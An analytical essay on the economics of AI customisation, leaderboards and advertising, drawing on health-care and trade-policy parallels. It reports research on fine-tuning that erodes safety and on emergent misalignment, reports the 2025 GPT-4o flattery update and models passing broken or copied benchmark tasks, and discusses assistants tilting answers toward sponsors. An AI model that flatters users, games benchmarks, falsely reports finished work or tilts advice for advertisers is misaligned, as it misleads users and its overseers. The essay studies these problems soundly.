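OpenAI called fine-tuning "the tailored option" in a 2025 report quoted by Tessl, but it is now closing its self-service fine-tuning platform. On 7 May 2026, it stopped accepting customers who had never fine-tuned a model, and from 6 January 2027 nobody will be able to start new training on the platform. Existing fine-tuned models will work only until their base models are retired, so a hospital that customised GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 will lose its version on 14 January 2027, three months after OpenAI announced the date.

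Other companies sell customers more control. *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025), from Amazon's cloud-computing business AWS, announced a service that lets customers start from unfinished versions of Amazon's Nova models, mix their own data with Amazon's, and set their own safety limits. VentureBeat quotes the chief executive of AWS promising a proprietary model "just for you". SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025) gives the price as $100,000 a year. The service falls between fine-tuning and training a private model from scratch. AWS argues that training from scratch is too expensive for most organisations, and that further training on a customer's data alone often makes a model lose general skills. AWS has a product to sell, but Lorica reports a similar problem at Thomson Reuters, where light fine-tuning improved models on the intended tasks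 but weakened other abilities. The company switched to more extensive training of an open-weight model as a result.

Demand for open-weight customisation appears strong. Inc. Russia reports that Fireworks AI, which runs and further trains such models for other businesses, passed $1 billion in annualised revenue in July 2026, and that Palo Alto Networks agreed in November to buy a similar firm, Applied Compute, for $4.5 billion. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, attributes much of the enthusiasm to a desire for control over data, the model's behaviour, and the risk that a supplier disappears or changes its terms. But a business that hires a specialist takes on a new supplier that it shares with other customers. Fireworks disclosed two security breaches in autumn 2026 that exposed data from several customers, including Uber and Notion.

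### What ordinary fine-tuning erodes

Fine-tuning can change model behavior that the customer did not mean to change, as Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) found in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave models 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5, and the harmfulness rate is the share that scored 5. The training data in the table was harmless. Alpaca and Dolly are collections of everyday instructions with helpful answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images.

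| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama-2-7b-Chat, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% and 31.8% | 0.3% and 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% and 23.9% | 0.6% and 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | Not tested | 0% and 18.8% |

When Qi and colleagues mixed up to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data, GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers fell to between 20% and 22%, still about four times its rate before fine-tuning. Safety consistently declined more for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning than for other categories. Fraud and malware mostly harm outsiders, and the customer's own count of good answers would not include that harm.

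These models are now old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current ones. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) reviews several causes that researchers have since proposed, including that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer and a small part of the model. If so, a customer could undo that training without noticing any change in the quality of ordinary work.

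### When narrow training has broad effects

In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed that fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior outside the task it is trained on, a result they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws. When they asked it questions unrelated to code, it gave misaligned answers, such as malicious advice or claims that AI should enslave humans, 20% of the time. The original model never did. The rate for the newer GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

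Training on secure code did not have this effect, and training on the same flawed code did not either when the user had asked for flaws, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the apparent intent behind the examples matters more than their content. The affected models generally still refused openly harmful requests, so a bank that checked its customised model only with a test like Qi and colleagues' could miss the problem.

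A customer's records may contain mistakes, even if the customer would never choose to train a model on insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports broad misalignment after training on incorrect advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This is a problem for a hospital that relies on its staff to spot bad examples, because subtle errors are easier to miss. Checking may not be enough if the examples come from another model. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, number sequences generated by a misaligned model could make a second model misaligned, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations.

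Most of this evidence comes from artificial data in which every example has the same fault. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites Minder and colleagues' objection that such narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and their recommendation that researchers mix in harmless examples. Betley and colleagues add that when other researchers trained models on wrong answers written by people, the misaligned models also tended to become incoherent, which a customer would more easily notice. The experiments show that narrow training can have broad effects, but not how often a typical business customisation has them.

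*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared training on insecure and secure code in four model families, including the newer Qwen3.5, and found that alignment fell in all four after training on insecure code.

Repairs can be incomplete too. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes a GPT-4o model that was trained first on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. It gave almost no misaligned answers on standard tests, but when the prompt resembled the original coding data, misaligned answers returned on two of the eight test questions. A customer that bought such a model could find no problem in the standard tests and then use it for coding.

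The base model still influences where problems appear after fine-tuning. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity as they read test questions before narrow training, and could predict from it how well aligned the answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Customers who fine-tune the same base model on different data may therefore share some weak points.

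### Gains for the customer and losses for outsiders

Fine-tuning removes two difficulties of common agency. A hospital that pays to train its own copy receives the whole benefit, so it cannot free-ride on the bank. If the hospital's own staff or a separate firm does the work, it doesn't take the developer's engineers away from the bank's enquiries. Fine-tuning also lets a principal pay to meet needs that are too unusual to influence the base model, such as those involving C3 AI's programming system.

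Fine-tuning gives no principal a new reason to maintain a quality that protects outsiders, and it may remove the principal that had one. If a customer's fine-tuned copy refuses fewer fraudulent requests, the victims bear the loss, so the customer has no reason to pay for a repair, just as the bank and the ministry had no reason to give up the profile feature.

Customisation also makes protection more expensive. Testing one model shared by 50 customers costs the developer 3, or 0.06 per customer, whereas testing 50 customised copies costs 150. The developer may also have less reason to test. Its reputation suffers if a model it runs causes a scandal, but if a customer downloads the weights and alters them, the developer may be able to blame the customer for what the altered copy does. The developer usually can't see how such a copy behaves, and when it fixes a fault in the base model, the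 copy keeps the fault until its owner decides to retrain it.

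## Evidence from older common agents: health care, government bureaus and trade policy

A hospital cannot make a separate copy of itself for each insurer, so American hospitals have long worked for several at once. The hospital is the agent and the insurers are its principals. The largest is Medicare, the federal programme that mainly insures people aged 65 and over. In 2002, it accounted for 40% of payments to hospitals.

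### Why insurers share the gain from better care

Suppose a hospital could hire a team to plan each patient's discharge and follow-up care. The team costs $600,000 a year and saves the insurers $1 million, mostly by preventing readmissions. An insurer with 40% of the patients saves $400,000, so it would lose $200,000 by paying for the team alone. Its rivals would save $600,000 without paying anything and could use the money to undercut its premiums. The hospital could reserve the team for the paying insurer's patients, but its staff would then have to follow two routines and check each patient's insurance first. Patients also change insurers, so an insurer may pay to prevent an illness that another insurer would have had to cover years later.

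Glazer and McGuire (2002), in *Multiple payers commonality and free riding health care*, modelled a provider that sets some elements of quality at the same level for all its patients. A public payer like Medicare sets a price and accepts any willing provider, while a private payer chooses its providers and pays according to quality. The provider compromises between the two. The private payer can dilute a change that Medicare makes, or partly correct a mistake in Medicare's prices. If Medicare takes this into account, it can set its price too low and let the private payer fund the shared quality. Glazer and McGuire offer this as a new hypothesis for why Medicare had struggled to win health plans' acceptance.

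*Sticking points* (Frandsen, Powell and Rebitzer, 2019) models a failure of coordination among insurers. In the example, if the other insurers already pay $360,000 towards the discharge team, the insurer with 40% of patients gains by adding the missing $240,000. If the others pay nothing, it also pays nothing. Frandsen and colleagues call the worse outcome a sticking point, where insurers settle on contracts with weak incentives although other stable contracts would suit everyone better. They use the idea to explain why American insurers so often pay a fee for each service and why care is poorly coordinated.

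In this example, a joint announcement could move the insurers to the better contracts, and none would want to go back. Free-riders, by contrast, would return to underpaying unless something bound them. But both models offer explanations for patterns people had already noticed, and fee-for-service payment also has simpler explanations, such as that services are easy to count.

### When Medicare changed its payments

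Medicare has twice changed how it deals with randomly chosen providers, which let researchers measure the effects on other insurers' patients. In 2016, it made hospitals in 67 metropolitan areas responsible for the full cost of a hip or knee replacement, including care in the 90 days after discharge. This gave hospitals a reason to send patients home instead of to a nursing facility. The reform applied to traditional Medicare, which paid for 40% of these admissions, but not to Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover people eligible for Medicare. Einav and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized trial shows healthcare payment reform has equal-sized spillover effects*, compared the 67 areas with 104 others, using a sample of about 1,500 hospitals and 400,000 patients.

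The other change was a warning letter that Medicare sent to randomly selected doctors in 2015 to discourage overuse of antipsychotic drugs. The letter didn't mention private insurance. In *Common Practice*, Barnett, Olenski and Sacarny (2023) measured its effect on prescriptions for both Medicare and privately insured patients.

| Change | Result measured | Medicare's own patients | Other insurers' patients |
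|---|---|---|---|
| Joint replacement payments | Share discharged to an institution | Down 3.4 percentage points | Down 3.3 percentage points |
| Warning letters | Antipsychotic prescribing | Down 17% | Down 12% |

Doctors and hospitals therefore seem to change how they treat everyone when one large payer gives them reason to. Barnett and colleagues infer that doctors find it costly to keep a separate style of practice for each insurer. In the joint replacement trial, hospitals where the reform targeted more of the patients also changed their treatment of the other patients more. According to *The Spillover Effects of a Nationwide Medicare Bundled Payment Reform*, by the research centre J-PAL, this suggests that overhauling discharge practices has a fixed cost, which hospitals are more willing to pay when the reform covers more of their patients. *Association of Mandatory Bundled Payments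 for Joint Replacement With Use of Postacute Care* similarly reports larger effects on Medicare Advantage patients in hospitals where they made up a smaller share of patients.

The evidence is more mixed than the table suggests. *The spillover effects of Medicare's comprehensive care for joint replacement (CJR) model* (Kim and Jacobson, 2025) cites two studies of insurance claims that found no effect of the reform on other insurers' patients, and a Florida study that found effects even on patients having other procedures. In Kim and Jacobson's own study of 312,914 joint replacements in California, discharges home rose by 3.4% for traditional Medicare patients, 4.7% for Medicare Advantage patients and 2.3% for patients outside Medicare. But California had only three metropolitan areas under the new payments and 23 without them. When Kim and Jacobson allowed for this small number, the reduction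 in length of stay for non-Medicare patients was no longer statistically significant.

Private insurers may also have copied Medicare's terms. *In the Shadow of a Giant* (2017) reports that when Medicare raises its fee for a doctor's service by $1, private insurers raise theirs by $1.16. If insurers near the treated hospitals adopted similar payments for joint replacements, their patients' care would have changed even if hospitals had chosen care separately for each insurer's patients. This explanation works less well for the letters, because they changed no fees.

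None of this proves that insurers pay too little for shared improvements. Medicare went ahead with both changes even though other insurers benefited. Barnett and colleagues come closer by estimating that a similar campaign run by private insurers would prevent half as much prescribing as one run by a planner who cared about all patients and could target the letters better. Part of that gap comes from the insurers' limited information rather than from free-riding. American health plans that share more doctors also tend to converge on lower quality scores. Free-riding could produce that pattern, but so could other differences between plans that share many doctors and plans that share few.

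When one insurer prompts a practice to change how it works, the change can also cost other insurers money. Between 2014 and 2016, Arkansas Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, certified primary care practices that reorganised to coordinate care better. Hinde, West and colleagues (2020), in *Did Arkansas' Medicaid Patient-Centered Medical Home Program Have Spillover Effects*, compared commercially insured patients whose practices gained certification at different times. In practices that joined early, spending on these patients rose by 13% and outpatient visits by 5.7%, with no fall in emergency visits or hospital admissions. A commercial insurer that cared only about its costs would have wanted to discourage the reorganisation. Its patients may still have benefited, since Hinde and colleagues say they had high unmet health needs.

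### Patients whom no bonus covers

England's National Health Service has a single payer, so another insurer's response cannot explain changes there. Twenty-four hospital trusts in the north-west began to earn bonuses in October 2008 for good care in three emergency conditions and three planned procedures. The bonuses depended mostly on 25 measures of how staff delivered care, and equalled only 2% to 4% of the revenue from those treatments.

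Britteon, Kristensen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Spillover Mechanisms of Payment Incentives on the Outcomes for Non‐Targeted Patients*, studied patients with one of 50 emergency conditions that the bonus scheme did not cover. They compared changes in death rates in the north-west with changes elsewhere in England between 2007 and 2011. Overall, deaths rose slightly, but the increase was not statistically significant. The death rate rose by 0.321 percentage points for patients whose doctors had no contact with the scheme, even through colleagues in their specialty. But it fell by 0.008 points for every additional patient covered by the scheme that a doctor treated per quarter.

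Britteon and colleagues conclude that hospitals moved resources towards the rewarded patients, while doctors who treated those patients learned things that helped other patients too. Unrewarded work therefore seems to have both competed with rewarded work and benefited from it in the same hospitals. The hospitals also redistributed patients among doctors, which may explain some of the change. If sicker patients went to doctors outside the scheme, those doctors' results would have worsened even if their care had not.

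### Bureaus with several overseers

A government bureau may answer to a legislature, a president and the courts, each with different aims. In Dixit's model, such principals offset one another's rewards and leave officials with weak incentives. In *Incentive Differences of Public and Private Firms*, Zhang (2004) ranks this among the most prominent explanations for the public sector's weaker incentives and notes that James Q. Wilson's 1989 survey of American agencies fits it.

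Voorn, van Genugten and van Thiel (2019), in *Multiple principals, multiple problems*, link conflict between principals to unusual freedom for the agent. For example, a bureau that receives opposite instructions from Congress and the White House can side with whichever suits it in each case. Voorn and colleagues discuss elections as a remedy, because elections let many principals hand control of the agent to one representative.

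The statistical evidence that Zhang cites compares sectors or types of employer, not bureaus that have few overseers with bureaus that have many. Burgess and Metcalfe (1999) found that in 1990 performance-related pay was less common in Britain's public sector than in its private sector. But public and private employers also differ in their aims, their work and the people they attract. Roomkin and Weisbrod (1999) found that top managers received larger bonuses at for-profit American hospitals than at nonprofit ones. Both kinds of hospital usually deal with several insurers, so the number of payers probably doesn't explain the difference.

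Zhang also describes a rival theory, by Corneo and Rob, in which incentives can be weak even with one principal. In their model, workers enjoy cooperating, and a bonus for individual output makes them cooperate less. A private employer cares only about profit, but a public employer also values its workers' enjoyment, so it offers a smaller bonus.

Zhang adds the possibility of cheating. When a supervisor counts a programmer's hours at the keyboard, those hours may be spent chatting with friends. A strong bonus then overpays workers who are good at inflating the count. If workers differ more in their readiness to cheat than in their taste for cooperation, the private employer offers the weaker bonus, because only the private employer cares about overpaying. The number of overseers is the same throughout, so we can learn little about common agency from the strength of bonuses alone.

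A better test would compare bureaus that do the same work for different numbers of overseers, such as waste companies owned by two municipalities and waste companies owned by ten. Even this comparison would be weaker than Medicare's trials, because municipalities choose whether to share a service. If they mostly share services that are hard to run, a company with ten owners might perform poorly because its service is hard to run rather than because it has many owners.

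### The weight of general welfare in trade policy

Goldberg and Maggi estimated from differences in protection among American industries that the government gave general welfare at least 50 times the weight it gave contributions. At a weight of 50, the government would refuse a $1 contribution for any policy that cost the country more than 2 cents. Such a high weight is puzzling in a model that explains protection by lobbying, because it implies that lobbying has very little influence.

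An invented example shows where such a high number can come from. Suppose a tariff of t dollars on each imported tyre gives domestic tyre makers 100t million dollars and costs the country as a whole 20t² million. If only the tyre makers lobby, and they make truthful offers, a government that puts weight a on welfare chooses the tariff that maximises

100t − 20at².

The tariff is t = 2.5/a, which is $2.50 when a is 1 and 5 cents when a is 50. A researcher who observes a 5-cent tariff will therefore estimate a weight of 50.

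Now suppose carmakers, who buy tyres, would lose 90t million dollars from the tariff and lobby against it. The two lobbies' offers together rise by only 10t million dollars, so the government chooses t = 0.25/a. A tariff of 5 cents now implies a weight of 5. A researcher who overlooks the carmakers would get an estimate ten times too high.

The same mistake can arise without opposition. If each tyre maker leaves the lobbying to the others, so together they offer only a tenth of what the tariff is worth to them, a weight of 5 again produces a tariff of 5 cents. An international agreement that capped tariffs would also make a government look more concerned with welfare than it was.

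Anyone trying to infer an AI company's concern for outsiders from its products would have the same difficulty. A company that has never built anything like the profile tool may care a great deal about the people in the profiles, or it may have received no serious offer to build one.

### How far AI developers resemble these agents

An improvement to a base model reaches everyone who uses the new version, much as a better discharge routine at a hospital reaches every insurer's patients. But a developer can charge more for the improved model and leave customers who refuse to pay with the old one. A hospital would find it much harder to withhold good discharge planning from some of its patients. Free-riding should therefore be more common for work that a developer cannot easily sell separately, such as finding a model's rare errors.

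The size of the principals matters too. Medicare paid for two in five joint replacements, so it could gain from changing hospitals' habits even if it acted alone. A bank that provides 2% of an AI developer's revenue has much less reason to try to change the developer's habits by itself. A large government customer might have enough at stake, as long as its departments bought together.

Quality is hard to measure in both settings. Hospital records show whether a patient went home after a knee replacement, but they contain little about how well she walks a year later. A bank's records show that an enquiry closed without staff stepping in, but not whether the customer received good advice.

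AI models differ from hospital wards because they can be copied. A ward has a limited number of beds and nurses, so patients whose treatment is rewarded can take them from other patients. A developer with enough computing power can run more copies of its model for a bank without slowing down the copies that serve a hospital. The English evidence on diverted resources is therefore more relevant to a developer's engineers and training runs than to the copies it runs for clients.

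AI models also change faster than hospitals do. In north-west England, specialist staff had to monitor doctors regularly and retrain junior doctors who were there only on short placements. A developer can change a model's behaviour for every customer in one update. Customers who change what they reward might see the effect within months, and could correct a bad measure sooner than an insurer could. But research may be too slow to keep up with these changes. Kim and Jacobson's study of joint replacements up to 2017 appeared in 2025. After a similar delay, a study of an AI model would describe one that few customers still used.

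Doctors also owe a duty of care to every patient they treat, whoever pays, and Medicare's reform of joint replacements included minimum quality standards. These obligations give patients some protection even when no bonus depends on their care. An AI developer has few comparable duties to a benefit claimant who gets a wrong answer from the ministry's model, so unrewarded aspects of quality could fall further in AI than they have in hospitals.

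## Public leaderboards as a shared performance measure

American insurers can look up what happened to their own patients, but many customers of an AI company have no such records when they choose a model. Few have the resources to test a dozen models themselves. These customers use a public leaderboard instead, which ranks models by their results on a common test.

Suppose 1,000 customers each pay $20,000 a year, and 300 of them buy whichever of two rival models ranks higher. First place is then worth $6 million a year to a developer. No single customer could offer that much, so a shared ranking can overcome the weak incentives that separate principals often create. But the 300 customers now act like one large principal with one narrow measure. If the hospital and the bank are among them, the hospital rewards finding dose errors, and the bank rewards answering customers well, only as far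 as doing so raises the model's score.

A real single principal would choose how strongly to reward that measure. In the earlier example of a hospital that wanted safe letters but could pay only for signed ones, the best bonus was 0.4 of the value of a unit of safety. Above 0.8, the bonus would do more harm than good, because the company's effort, most of it polishing, would cost more than the added safety was worth. With a leaderboard, the bonus instead grows with the number of customers who follow it, and no customer has a reason to stop following it when the bonus passes 0.8.

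### From votes to scores

The best-known leaderboard is Arena, which began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes its voting procedure. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors cannot judge a model by its reputation.

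A simple average of wins would favour models that met weak opponents. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, used the Bradley–Terry model instead. It gives each AI model m a coefficient ξₘ and sets the probability that m beats another model k at

1 / (1 + exp(ξₖ − ξₘ)).

A program finds the coefficients that best fit all the votes. On the scale used for chess ratings, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. If model A wins 60% of its votes against B, its odds are 1.5 to 1, a lead of about 70 points. If B wins two thirds of its votes against C, its odds are 2 to 1, a lead of about 120 points. A therefore leads C by about 190 points and should win 75% of votes between them, even if no votes have compared the two directly. A 10-point lead means winning only 51.4% of votes.

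Because the scores are estimates, Chiang and colleagues also calculated a confidence interval for each. Their approximate ranking places one model above another only if its whole interval lies above the other's, so several models can share a rank. They found that the votes agreed well with experts' ratings.

First place can still depend on very few votes. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* describes work at MIT and IBM in which removing 2 of 57,477 votes changed the leader. The researchers searched for the most influential votes. The two models that swapped places were both versions of GPT-4, so a customer who bought the wrong one would have lost little. But if customers look only at first place, a developer can gain or lose a lot of revenue over a quality difference that hardly matters to those customers.

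### Publishing the best of several variants

A developer can also raise its score without improving its model. Suppose it has ten equally good variants of a model, and each one's score contains random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer tests all ten and publishes only the highest score, that score will be about 15 points too high on average. With two variants the gain is about 6 points, and with 27 it is about 20.

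In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that some developers tested many model variants on Arena under anonymous labels and could keep the weaker results private. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories between January and March 2025. Their data covered about 2 million Arena contests between January 2024 and April 2025, with 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard.

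To see how much this could help, Singh and colleagues submitted the same small model twice. It scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models in between. Two different candidates for a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that the confidence intervals for the identical models overlap, so the gap is ordinary statistical noise. This is correct. If each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, two identical models would differ by 17 points or more about a quarter of the time. But this doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer that is allowed to publish the higher of two scores benefits from that noise.

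The two sides also disagree about the size of the benefit. Singh and colleagues report their simulation's result inconsistently, as a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another. LMArena objects that they chose the spread of scores arbitrarily. It estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which implies a standard deviation of about 5 points. The intervals in Singh and colleagues' experiment were roughly 20 points either way, which suggests a standard deviation closer to the 10 points assumed above. So a gain of 10 to 20 points seems more plausible than 100.

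LMArena adds that the gain disappears as new votes arrive. In the example, an equal number of new votes would cut the error from 15 points to about 8. Customers who chose a supplier in launch week would already have relied on the higher score.

Some of the gain from testing variants may be real. If the ten variants also differ in true quality, with a standard deviation of another 10 points, the best score will be about 22 points above the average variant's true quality, and half of that gap will come from choosing a better model. LMArena calls it "a good thing" that the site helps developers find their best models, though "best" here means preferred by the Arena's voters, which may not be what the hospital needs.

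Developers with many models on the site also see more of its prompts. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI 20.4%. Past prompts help predict future ones, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappeared word for word in January.

Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on different mixtures of data and compared them with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta. ArenaHard is a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena, and MMLU is a general knowledge test.

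| Share of training data from the Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Training on Arena data more than doubled the win rate but did not improve general knowledge. LMArena points out that an AI model judged the ArenaHard answers, so the experiment does not show how human voters would have judged them. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate closely with the Arena's. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a developer can train for this kind of question, but weaker evidence of how many leaderboard points the training would add.

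### The rules in late 2026

Under the October 2026 rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, developers may still test several variants before release, as capacity allows. Arena shares the results with them privately, and they can withdraw a variant during the test. But once a publicly available model enters testing, Arena will not stop the test and will publish the score.

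Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on private variants, perhaps three at a time. Arena has adopted neither, but it now lists the models it retires, which they had also requested. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 it has also marked scores from anonymous testing as preliminary until the model receives enough fresh votes after release. The October rules set no minimum number of fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, LMArena had proposed 2,000 for developers that tested more than ten variants in parallel.

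Arena has also tightened some rules. The April 2026 version of its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026) let a developer choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, for the test of its public model. The October version omits that permission. Since May 2026, Arena has also corrected some of its scores for two biases it found in votes from converted one-to-one chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered earlier in the conversation.

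These changes make the scores more accurate as a measure of what voters prefer. They can't make voters' preferences match a particular customer's needs.

### What pleases users

The Arena's visitors ask about what interests them. Singh and colleagues cite a published sample of 33,000 conversations that contains dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. Questions about one country's housing benefit are presumably rare too, so a ministry that buys the top-ranked model learns little from its rank about how well it will answer claimants.

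In April 2025, Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental on LMArena's leaderboard. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described it as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version of Llama 4. Until then, a customer who downloaded Llama 4 because of its ranking got a different model from the one ranked. Arena now requires a developer that releases a model early on the site to confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, and removes the score if it is not.

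Developers also collect approval from their own users and can train on it directly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter people, endorse their doubts and anger, and encourage impulsive decisions. It began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery.

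The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

A thumbs-up records how a user feels on reading an answer. If the answer encourages her to quit her job, the harm comes months later, when she is no longer rating that conversation. So even a user who rates honestly can reward an answer that is bad for her. This problem differs from the neglect of outsiders because the person harmed is also a principal. The flattery was also quicker to correct, because millions of people could see it for themselves, whereas perhaps nobody but the claimant will ever notice a wrong reply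 about benefits.

### Tests with fixed answers

Charm helps a model less on a test that checks whether its answers are correct. SWE-bench Pro, for example, gives AI models tasks from the histories of real software projects. The model writes a change to the code, which passes if it satisfies tests that the model cannot see. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for the older SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks had increasingly leaked into training data.

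OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in July. In eight months, the share of the 731 public tasks that leading models passed had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit in which an automated filter flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken (27.4%), and experienced software engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). Some tests required details missing from the instructions, such as a particular way of writing the solution. Others checked so little that an incomplete solution could pass.

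A model that passed 80.3% completed 587 tasks. Only 531 tasks were sound according to the first review and 482 according to the engineers, so the model must have passed at least 56 broken tasks by the first count or 105 by the second. Tests that checked too little would explain some of these passes, and copying may explain others. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

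Still, broken tasks do not explain the whole improvement. The pass rate rose by 57 percentage points, and broken tasks can account for at most 34 of those points, so at least 23 came from sound tasks. The audit therefore gives more reason to doubt small differences between leading models than to doubt the general progress.

Anyone who relied on the benchmark could have paid for such an audit, but each could hope that someone else would. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports an independent check of the entire set, which judged 15% to 24% of the cases unsolvable. The benchmark's maintainers did not reply when told of the problem. OpenAI had its own reason to pay for an audit, since it uses such results in decisions about safety and deployment. A developer that wanted a high score only for advertising would have had less reason to look for faults in the test.

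### The case for sharing a measure

Despite these faults, most customers would know less without leaderboards. If a careful comparison of the leading models costs $200,000, 1,000 customers would have to spend $200 million to each run their own, and most would probably go without. A published result serves all of them, which removes much of the free-riding that weakens monitoring. The Arena's voters do the comparing in return for free use of the models.

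Arena has principals too, because someone must pay to run the site. By June 2026, its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualised revenue (Constantin, 2026, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*). If the developers it ranks are among its paying customers, they have some influence over its rules, while a hospital that reads the leaderboard for free has none.

A leaderboard can also cover qualities that no customer would have paid to measure. On 8 October 2026, Arena introduced an Alignment Index, which uses records of AI agents working for real users. It counts failures such as taking unauthorised actions and falsely claiming to have finished a task. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) describes another public ranking, of 24 models, based on 904 scenarios designed to test 37 kinds of behaviour, including honesty and manipulation. Models that did well on one kind tended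 to do well on others. If that pattern holds, rewarding a few of these behaviours might improve the rest. But the pattern might not last if developers began to train for the behaviours that raise their rank.

New measures also need revision. Until September 2026, Arena scored an agent's "steerability" by whether it fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to earn credit, and one that was right the first time earned none. Arena then changed the formula to count every turn it could judge. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommended regularly revising an incomplete objective like this, and a leaderboard's operator can do so once for every customer.

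Whether safety rankings affect purchases is much less clear. The Decoder reports that companies use preference rankings to market their models, but there seems to be no good evidence that a poor safety ranking reduces a developer's sales. The theory suggests that buyers will respond to some of these measures more than others. A bank has good reason to avoid an agent that falsely reports a task as finished, because the bank will have to redo the work. A public score can also measure unauthorised actions that harm strangers, but the bank has no stake in preventing them unless it fears a scandal or a fine. A study could test this by comparing contract renewals before and after the launch of the Alignment Index, for developers whose models ranked unexpectedly high or low.

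## Assistants paid for by advertisers and used by the public

Most people who use an AI assistant have no paid subscription. The Decoder's *OpenAI will soon test ads in ChatGPT* cites early-2025 estimates that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users paid for it. Advertisers now help cover the cost of serving the other users.

A company that runs such an assistant is a two-sided platform, a business that serves two groups and earns money from one because the other is there. Both groups are principals. Advertisers pay the company, often for a measured result such as a click. Users reward it with attention and can penalise it by leaving. dfewer, in *Advertising Will Change AI*, expects developers to favour advertisers because they bring the real money. Whether developers do so depends on how much they lose when users leave.

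### When leaving works

Suppose a user asks which kettle to buy. If the company has the assistant favor a sponsor's kettle, the sponsor pays the company $3, and the user gets a kettle worth $4 less to her. This reduces joint value by $1, but users of a free assistant make no offers, so they can't outbid the sponsor.

Suppose also that her future use is worth $20 to the company and that she will leave if she notices the tilt. Tilting the answer earns the company an extra $3 but risks losing the $20, so it pays only if the chance that she notices is below 15%. Above that, the company earns more by answering honestly.

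This calculation doesn't include her own loss of $4, so a tilt that cost her $400 would be just as profitable unless larger losses are easier to notice. She can't compare the answer she got with the one she would otherwise have received, and if the kettle disappoints her, she may blame its maker. She may also keep using the assistant because its rivals tilt their answers too. Publicity can partly make up for this. If one tester's discovery would drive away every user, a 15% chance that anyone finds out is enough to keep the answers honest.

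Advertising can also give a company a reason to improve its answers. *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026) models advertising revenue from a user as rising with the quality of the service, because richer conversations reveal more about what she wants to buy. The paper acknowledges that current industry practice does not establish this causal link. If the link holds, the company gains most from improving conversations about shopping. A better answer about housing benefit would earn it little from advertisers, except by keeping the user on the platform.

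### Advertising in ChatGPT

Search engines faced this conflict before AI assistants did. Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote in an early paper that they expected advertising-funded search engines to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* quotes this warning and notes that Google now gets most of its revenue from advertising.

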